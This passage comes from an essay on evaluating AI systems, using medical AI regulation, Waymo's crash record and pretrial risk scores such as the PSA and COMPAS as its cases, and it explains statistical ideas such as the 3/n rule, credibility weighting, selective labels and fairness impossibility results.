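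A board might also be more hesitant to suspend an AI system than a doctor. When it suspends a doctor, her patients have to find someone else, but if it suspended a system that thousands of clinics use, all of those clinics would lose it on the same day.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups would benefit from that arrangement, but it is hard to see how a small clinic could evaluate a language model. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments, including theirs, and many conflicted with each other.

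### Why an exam may be weaker evidence for an AI

The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency". It wants the FDA to test devices on specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to call for help, and not to imply that a device has general or human-like competence. The Chamber represents companies whose devices would be tested, so it has a reason to prefer narrow tests. It still has a point, because people read more into a doctor's exam result than the exam measures.

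A written exam can't show whether a doctor will notice that a patient looks much sicker than he claims to be. But someone who has learned enough medicine to do well has usually spent years around patients, and the diligence that helped her study probably helps on the ward too. Because these skills tend to go together in people, a score on one is evidence about the others. This may partly explain why patients of higher-scoring doctors are less likely to die.

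A language model can learn the exam material from text without ever dealing with a patient. It may therefore have the knowledge without the skills that usually come with it in a person. Goldman's ratio for expert agreement, described earlier, can be adapted to show what this does to the evidence. A pass should raise our confidence in a candidate according to this ratio:

P(passes, given that the candidate would be safe in practice) ÷ P(passes, given that the candidate would not be)

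Suppose 95% of medical graduates who would be safe clinicians pass the licensing exam, as do 40% of those who wouldn't. Safe graduates are then about 2.4 times as likely to pass as unsafe ones, so a pass is moderately good evidence of safety. But if 99% of language models pass whether or not they would be safe, a pass is no evidence of safety. These numbers are invented, but the second case isn't far-fetched. Digital Health Insights reports that an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US licensing exam in 2023, when few people would have let it treat patients.

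Models that do well on one written test usually do well on others. But that correlation doesn't show whether they also do well in conversations with worried people who leave things out, which is what a patient needs to know.

The FDA's ten elements would leave less to inference, because testers would check follow-up questions and dose calculations separately instead of assuming that a device good at one is good at the other. But the agency starts from the fact that nobody can test every input, so someone will still have to infer how the device handles untested cases from how it handled the tested ones.

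### What happens when people use the model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested one such inference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

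| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models on their own | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group. Conversation transcripts help explain why. Users often left out important details, and the models didn't always draw them out. Sometimes a model mentioned the right condition along with others, and the user settled on a wrong one. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain and received opposite advice.

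A developer who looked only at the 94.9% would have expected a very useful product. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with simulated patients played by other AI models, and found that their results didn't predict how real people would do. That matters for the FDA, which is considering using virtual patients to automate some of its tests.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in spring 2024. Systems from 2026 are much stronger and may be better at asking for a missing symptom, so the size of the gap in this study is a poor guide to the gap today. Better exam scores can't show whether the gap has changed, because these models already scored well on the diagnostic part. Finding out would take another trial with current models and ordinary users.

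The models did less well at choosing the right course of action. Even when given the whole scenario, they got only 56.3% of these decisions right, so the users were not responsible for all of the errors.

### Rubrics written by doctors

Computers can easily mark thousands of multiple-choice answers, but patients don't give doctors a list of options to choose from. Developers have therefore turned to rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues described in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 marking criteria, which 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries helped to write. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model writes the next reply in the conversation, and another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets.

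Suppose a parent asks about a six-week-old baby with a fever. A doctor might award 10 points for telling the parent to get urgent care, 5 for asking about feeding and 5 for plain language, and subtract 8 for suggesting ibuprofen. A reply that recommends urgent care in plain language but also suggests ibuprofen would get 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 20, or 35%.

*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) sorts evaluations into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by models. HealthBench combines all three. It has a fixed set of questions, doctors set the standards, and a model marks the answers. The doctors' part is peer judgement, since they decide that urgent care is worth 10 points and plain language 5, and a different group might have chosen 10 and 2. They set these values before seeing the AI's answer, so a fluent reply can't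 lead them to lower the standard.

A rubric also avoids part of the problem with agreement rates. A doctor may know what a complete answer should contain and still leave some of it out when tired, so an AI system can outscore the people who wrote the criteria. But the system gets no credit for a correct point that none of them thought of, and it can lose marks for contradicting a mistake they share.

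HealthBench is weak on independence, because OpenAI created it, supplies the model that marks it and sells models that compete on it. If a company built a device on an OpenAI model and offered its HealthBench score as evidence, that would seem to fall short of the independence the FDA has in mind. HealthBench is also limited because each model writes only one reply to a fixed conversation, so it doesn't test whether the parent would have understood the advice or acted on it.

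### Supervised practice and monitoring

Defenders of the medical model can reply that passing an exam isn't enough to let a doctor practise. Doctors first spend years in residency, where supervisors should find out if they can't talk to patients. On this view, clinical confirmation is meant to catch the failure that Bean and colleagues found. A licensing board could keep an AI system under supervision until it had worked well with real users, and monitoring could catch any failures that supervision missed.

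AI is in some ways easier to supervise than a resident. Testers can give it 10,000 cases in a night and repeat the whole exam whenever its developer changes it. They will need to, because the company that makes the underlying model may update it without the device maker's involvement. Innolitics once proposed to the FDA that device makers rerun a test every night to catch such updates. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would let the agency review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

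The strength of the reply depends on the kind of supervision. Shadow deployment wouldn't have caught the problem in the Oxford-led study, because users never see the device's answers and so can't misunderstand them. Actors might not reveal it either if they have learned to report every symptom. Evaluators can see how ordinary users go wrong only if those users rely on the device, or at least try to.

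Reviewing samples also has limits. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and clinicians review a random 500 each month. The chance that they see no dangerous advice in a given month is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If the device has 100,000 conversations a month, about 100 people will have received such advice by the end of it. If reviewers know which topics are risky, they could improve their odds by concentrating on those.

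This bears on the most contested question in the discussion paper. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the FDA as considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before release tests one version of a device at one moment, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. It also says the change would save companies money. Lenz notes that FDA guidance on other devices already allows a similar trade, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

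Monitoring can reveal more than a study of a frozen version, as Innolitics says, but it finds failures only after they have reached patients. A resident sees perhaps a dozen patients on her first day, with a senior doctor nearby, while a popular app could advise thousands before anyone has read a transcript. A regulator that wanted something closer to residency could limit how many patients a device may serve at first, as Utah does with its first 250, and raise the limit only after researchers had checked what happened to those patients.

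## Driverless cars: trust based on a record of outcomes

Driverless taxis are a good way to test whether outcomes alone can make an AI system trustworthy, without a panel of expert drivers to approve its driving, because crashes are easy to detect. When a taxi hits something, its sensors record the collision at once, and there is often a damaged car or a police report. People may argue about who was at fault, but they seldom dispute that there was a crash. Harm from bad medical advice, by contrast, may take months to appear, and people may never connect it with the software.

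### What a permit requires

A learner driver usually takes a theory test and then drives for about half an hour beside an examiner. The examiner has to infer from this how the learner will drive for decades, including on icy roads the learner has never seen. As with medical exams, this inference is riskier for software, because skills that occur together in people may not occur together in a program.

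Driverless cars in the United States take no equivalent of a person's driving test. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and serving the public, and a company needs another agency's permission to charge for rides. To serve the public, the company has to define where and in what conditions its cars will drive, and certify that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that the cars are safe. A person's licence covers far more roads and weather conditions, but the person first has to pass a test with an independent examiner.

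Once driverless cars are on the road, companies have to report much more than human drivers do. California has required crash reports since 2014, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), since 2021. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, gives the example of a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, which counted as a crash until the federal rules changed in 2025. So regulators require less independent evidence before a driverless car goes on the road than they require of a human driver, but collect a much fuller record afterwards.

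### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without killing anyone. If the chance of a death in each mile is p, and the miles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. At the 95% confidence level, we can rule out any p that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate we can't rule out is therefore given by

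e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. They also calculated the distances for harder questions and for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths:

| What the record has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
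|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (with no events at all) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower than the human rate (if it is really 20% lower) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's fleet is now much bigger than the one they imagined. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million at the end of March. At that pace, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but the 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

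Most of these miles came after release, so passengers and other road users took part in the experiment. Waymo defends early release by citing RAND modelling in which introducing cars slightly better than human drivers early prevents more injuries than waiting for much better ones. This argument assumes the cars are already slightly better. Kalra and Paddock cite a 2016 study by Blanco and colleagues, which found that Google's cars hadn't driven far enough to show that they were better at avoiding injuries or deaths.

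Waymo's mileage doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the 3/n rule applies only to a record with no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off, according to the Arizona news report *Data*. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance needed to show a rate below 1.09 to about 435 million miles. The rate for human drivers has also changed. It fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022. Waymo says it doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles.

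Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since driverless cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and phone use, which are common causes of both. One Waymo study simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the study covered only the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers already have. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new danger, and a fault of that kind might cause no minor crashes before it caused a terrible one.

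### What Waymo's record shows

The most recent peer-reviewed paper behind Waymo's figures is by its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), and covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo's summary of the paper lists reductions in injury crashes of 96% at intersections, 92% for pedestrians, and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* also reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

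The company's newest figures are based on similar methods and nearly five times the mileage. In the table below, the human column is Waymo's estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last column gives 95% Poisson intervals, which account for chance in Waymo's own count but not for uncertainty in the human figure.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
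|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury, intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Any injury, one car into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Any injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Any injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Any injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

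The 88 crashes in the third row include those in which another driver hit the Waymo car, and software has a limited ability to keep a car from being hit from behind.

IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion, though it found a smaller reduction. Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and asked which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, for example, but not if someone complained of pain but left the scene. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Because of chance variation, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

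Even an outcome record requires some human judgement, because somebody has to decide which outcomes count. But the researchers would have to misjudge a lot of crashes to change the conclusion here. If they had missed half of the reportable crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate. This is good evidence, and it didn't require driving experts to approve individual decisions such as lane changes.

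### How to construct an average human driver

Waymo builds its human benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and from estimates of how far people drove. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the areas where Waymo operates. Busy districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so the benchmark weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

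It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles crashes as often as they do, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

NHTSA estimates that people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, a figure that includes no such correction. The airbag figure also helps to answer the objection that Waymo cars are safer only because they sometimes drive empty, since an airbag goes off whether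 or not anyone is inside.

The differences between cities are a better reason for caution. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix, yet its cars had a slightly higher injury crash rate in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles, compared with 0.56). The reduction is larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high as in Phoenix. The IIHS study found the reverse, a smaller reduction in San Francisco (35% fewer crashes) than in Phoenix (76% fewer). Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the differences between cities. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than for human drivers. The overall advantage seems solid, but the exact percentage for any one city deserves little weight.

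*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people in the latest cars. These figures don't support the argument some critics make, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that Waymo's record mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking because it compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Emergency braking also mainly prevents drivers from running into the car ahead, while Waymo's biggest advantage is at intersections.

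The critics are right that an average driver is a low bar. It would be better to compare the car with a sober, attentive driver if the passenger would otherwise ride with a careful friend, and with a professional driver if they would otherwise take an ordinary taxi. Police records can show how many drunk drivers crashed, but nobody can properly calculate the crash rate of sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drove.

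### Who publishes the record, and what it leaves out

Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The public therefore can't calculate a crash rate for any other company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. If one type of crash falls more than crashes overall, its share of the total shrinks. This can show that a company's cars have few intersection crashes relative to their other crashes, but not whether they crash too often.

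Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo for the number of miles driven. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage about threefold to create the whole 68% gap, which is hard to believe. Waymo also lets researchers match its crashes to the federal reports, and Waymo (2025) provides old versions of the data with notes on each change of method. This makes it harder for the company to quietly improve its figures by redefining a crash.

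According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks company dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. In December 2025, for instance, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The crash rate doesn't include illegal passes that hit nobody or stalled taxis that block fire engines. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. This is fair because police data omit such vehicles too, but it means that neither set of figures includes a cyclist who swerved to avoid a car and fell.

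Raw counts can also make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are. Infobae found 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal reports, but those reports cover any physical contact. In about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by a viral video. He is right about crash rates, because one crash can hardly change an estimate based on 271 million miles. But one incident can be strong evidence of a *defect*. If a Waymo drives past a school bus, every car with the same software may do the same, whereas a person who does it shows us only how that person drives.

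### Cases the system did not choose

Driving meets several of the conditions for a usable outcome record. There are many trials, crashes come to light quickly, and people mostly agree that the comparison should be with human drivers, though not on which ones. The results of the car's decisions can also be observed, whereas detaining a defendant prevents anyone from seeing what that person would have done if released. But a record can still mislead if the system chooses which cases it handles.

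Huang, in *Track Records*, notes that a top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than lesser colleagues. Someone who picks easy questions can look better than they are. Here is an invented example:

| | Human drivers | Driverless system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million easy miles | 2 | 3 |
| Crashes per million hard miles | 10 | 12 |
| Share of miles that are hard | 50% | 10% |
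| Crashes per million miles overall | 6 | 3.9 |

The system is worse than people on both easy and hard roads, yet its overall crash rate is 35% lower. To correct for this, we can calculate the crash rate people would have had on the system's mix of roads, with 90% of miles on easy roads and 10% on hard ones. That rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 crashes per million miles, and the system's rate is 39% higher.

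Waymo makes this kind of correction when it weights city districts. The method works only for differences measured in both groups. Late-night driving is more dangerous, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Its cars could look worse than they are if they do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, or better if they do a smaller share.

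Waymo has limited control over the trips its cars make within its service area, because passengers choose where to go, but it has much more control over the area itself. The cities in its record have no significant snow, and the cars drive only on roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo has also sensibly paused difficult work, such as freeway driving in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026, when it needed to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Because of these limits, the record is evidence only about mapped city streets in mild weather, and people in Minneapolis can't infer much from it about driving there in January.

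The cars can also request information from remote staff when the software can't interpret a situation. Any crash still counts against Waymo, so this help doesn't hide failures. But the record reflects the software and the staff working together, so a company that used the same software without the staff couldn't claim it.

Selection matters even more for systems that can decline a case. Utah's prescription AI referred 28% of requests to doctors. If it refers every difficult patient, the patients whose prescriptions it renews should do well even if it would decide difficult cases badly. Referring difficult patients is good practice, but the other patients' results don't show that the AI could safely handle the difficult cases too.

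Huang's own work finds another problem, which arises even without selection. In her simulation, scientists all estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, and they can see everyone's full record. When they also adopted the opinions of colleagues with the best records, the group became less accurate and worse at recognising who was good, because it settled too early on the views of a few. This matters less for driverless taxis, which don't rely on each other's opinions to avoid lorries, than for AI systems that learn from one another's answers.

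### A record from last year's software

A human driver changes gradually in the years after her driving test, but a software update can change thousands of cars overnight. If an update makes them worse at spotting cyclists, some of the 271 million miles will have been driven by software that is no longer on the road. Every car would also have the same fault at once, which breaks the 3/n rule's assumption that miles are independent.

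Waymo pools the crashes of all its versions. It argues that splitting the record would leave too few miles to judge each one, and that researchers also pool data when they study automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge what Waymo has done for road safety so far, but someone booking a taxi tonight wants to know about the version that will arrive. Recent versions do count for more in the total, since about 19% of the miles date from the last three months it covers, but most of the miles are older.

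Waymo's fleet drives about 3.9 million miles a week, and at its usual rate it should have 2.6 injury crashes in that time. An update that doubled that rate would produce about 5. But chance alone would produce 5 or more in roughly one week in eight, so Waymo would need several weeks to be confident that something was wrong. An increase in serious-injury crashes would take far longer to detect. These now happen about once every five months, and if an update doubled that rate, Waymo might well have replaced the version before anyone could tell.

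It would be too strict to throw away the old record after every update, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. Insurers use a method called credibility weighting for evidence that is only partly relevant:

estimate = Z × the system's own past rate + (1 − Z) × the rate for a wider group

Z is between 0 and 1. It might be 0.95 for a small change to the maps and 0.3 for a completely new driving model. With Z at 0.3 and human drivers as the wider group, the estimate would be 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 3.77, or about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. That is still below the human rate, but about four times Waymo's past rate. The formula doesn't determine Z, so someone has to judge how much the update changed, and the company's own employees know the most about that.

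Waymo could get better evidence by giving each update to a random half of the cars in a city. Both halves would then face the same streets, weather and passengers, which would also largely solve the selection problem. But half the cars would run the worse version until enough people had been hurt to show which one it was.

Waymo approves a new version using what it calls a safety case, a structured argument, with test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It doesn't rely on the crash record for approval, though the record helps to show whether earlier safety cases were right. If they were, that is a good reason to take the next one seriously, but an engineer still has to read it before the cars go out.

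## Pretrial risk scores: when the decision hides the outcome

Some American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released. When a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether he would have missed court or been arrested, so his case can't be used to test the score. By contrast, a driverless car's crashes are visible whatever the car does.

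### What the scores predict

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known scores, uses nine factors covering a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. It rates the defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. The arithmetic is simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that the PSA's designers seem to have used a standard regression and rounded the results to whole numbers. Most risk scores in use are of this older kind, and few use machine learning.

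In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner sees people shortly after their arrest. She can release a defendant on a "signature bond", which costs him nothing, or demand cash bail, which he must deposit before leaving jail. A second formula, which reflects the county's resources and its tolerance for risk, turns the PSA's results into a recommendation. Commissioners don't have to follow it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

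Researchers often measure how well a score ranks people by pairing defendants who got into trouble with defendants who didn't, then calculating how often the one who got into trouble had the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73, which is better than guessing but still puts many pairs in the wrong order.

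### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without seeing the defendants' scores. She releases 800 people and detains 200:

| | Returned to court | Missed court | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, low score | 630 | 70 | 0 |
| Released, high score | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Detained, low score | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Detained, high score | 0 | 0 | 150 |

The score correctly predicted whether 670 of the 800 people the judge released would miss court, an accuracy of 84%. Its accuracy for all 1,000 people could be anywhere from 67% to 87%, depending on what the 200 detained people would have done if released. We know even less about the 250 people with high scores. Between 16% and 76% of them would miss court if released.

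Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions select which cases get a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it arises wherever someone screens people in or out. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

The court's records can't show how many of the 150 detained people with high scores would have missed court. One option is to assume the same rate as for the 100 who were released, which was 40%. That might be right if the judge knew only what the score is based on, but she also met the defendants. If she released the 100 because each had a relative who promised to drive him to court, the other 150 were probably a worse risk. If she was just reacting to posture, 40% may be about right. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*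 (2026) notes that all the methods for filling in such outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

A careless developer can make the problem worse by training a program on raw attendance records. Detained defendants turn up in court because the jail brings them, so the program could give its best scores to the kind of people judges most often detain.

### Learning from lenient judges

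Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly solved this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In the courts they studied, chance determined which judge heard a case, so the judges saw much the same mix of defendants, but some released more of them than others. The lenient judges' records therefore show how some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed behaved after release.

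Here is the idea with invented numbers. Two judges each hear 1,000 cases.

- The lenient judge releases 900 people, and 90 of them miss court.
- The strict judge releases 800 people, and 75 of them miss court.
- Researchers have an algorithm pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900. The records show that 40 of those 100 missed court.

If the court had jailed those 100 as well, it would have released 800 people, and 50 of them would have missed court. That is 25 fewer than under the strict judge, and the calculation uses only observed behaviour.

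Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without increasing jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. By "crime" they mostly meant missing court. One reason the algorithm could do better was that strict judges jailed additional people from every level of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight, so they released high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jailed low-risk people accused of serious ones.

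Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges. Unlike an exact copy of a doctor, which would repeat all her mistakes, a model of what judges usually do can leave out their erratic decisions.

These results assume that cases were assigned to judges almost at random, and that the judges were trying to prevent the outcomes that the algorithm predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues chose courts where judges must by law consider only the risks of flight and rearrest, though a judge may still have wanted to spare a father who would lose his job. The gains remained when the researchers allowed for employment and marital status.

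The hardest assumption concerns the people whom even lenient judges jailed. In the example, the algorithm never decides about the lenient judge's other 100 defendants, so its results benefit from whatever she noticed about them. If it made every decision itself, it might release some of them. Kleinberg and colleagues could only rerun their simulation under different assumptions about what the judges had noticed.

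Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two later studies that suggest a more limited case for the algorithm. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes. Letting an algorithm take over where those mistakes occur would improve decisions, but whether it should take over everywhere depends on how one weighs the different errors. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges who could overrule a risk score and found that some did better than the score. Those judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted very little.

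### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica said another score, COMPAS, was racially biased. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the company Northpointe sold it to courts. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, black people were about half as likely as white people to have been rated low-risk.

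Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for everyone, because about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about their figures. ProPublica measured how many of the people who didn't reoffend had been wrongly flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe measured how many of the people COMPAS flagged did reoffend. A judge who sees a high rating needs Northpointe's figure. A defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's, which shows how likely he is to get a high rating anyway.

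*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the rates of wrong flags and missed reoffenders, so correcting it didn't end the dispute.

### Why a score can't satisfy both sides

Suppose a score flags some people in two groups of 1,000 as likely to reoffend. Half of Group A and 30% of Group B reoffend. In each group, 70% of the people flagged reoffend, as Northpointe would want, and the score misses 30% of the reoffenders.

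| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged (the row above ÷ 0.7) | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who don't reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Everyone who doesn't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 90 ÷ 700 = 12.9% |

A member of Group A who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as his counterpart in Group B. No designer had to intend this, because the other numbers force it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

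FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they can't also have the same FPR and the same FNR unless everyone the score flags reoffends.

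A developer can remove one inequality only by creating another. To lower Group A's false-positive rate to 12.9% with the same PPV, the score would have to miss 70% of Group A's reoffenders. If it had that lower rate but still missed only 30% of them, 84% of the people flagged in Group A would reoffend, compared with 70% in Group B.

In Chouldechova's version of the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the difference in base rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica found a larger gap, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

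Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both worked on the bail study, proved a related result with Manish Raghavan in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It covers scores that give each person a probability instead of a flag. Such a score is calibrated if, in each group, 20% of the people who score 20% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. They also ask that reoffenders have the same average score, y, in both groups, and that everyone else has the same average score, x. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of reoffenders in it. Dividing by the size of the group gives

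p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p)

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The one exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1 and the division is impossible.

Better prediction would shrink the gap between groups, so these results don't justify every gap. If 90% of the people flagged in the table reoffended instead of 70%, the false-positive rates would be 7.8% and 3.3%.

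Base rates can also be misleading, because courts usually measure reoffending by arrests. Suppose 40% of both groups commit a crime, but the police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will rate the first group as more dangerous. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on where the police patrol.

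Missing outcomes also make it hard to compare error rates by race. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), which uses bail data from New York City, shows that calculating these rates requires knowing how people would behave if judges released everyone. The data give only a range for this behavior, so the racial gap in error rates can also only be estimated as a range.

### The Dane County trial

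Simulations can't show what happens when real judges get a score. Dane County ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomised field trial of such a tool. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners and lawyers saw the PSA and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

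A commissioner can make two kinds of mistake. She may give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and the records show when this happens. She may also demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, but the records don't show how that person would have behaved.

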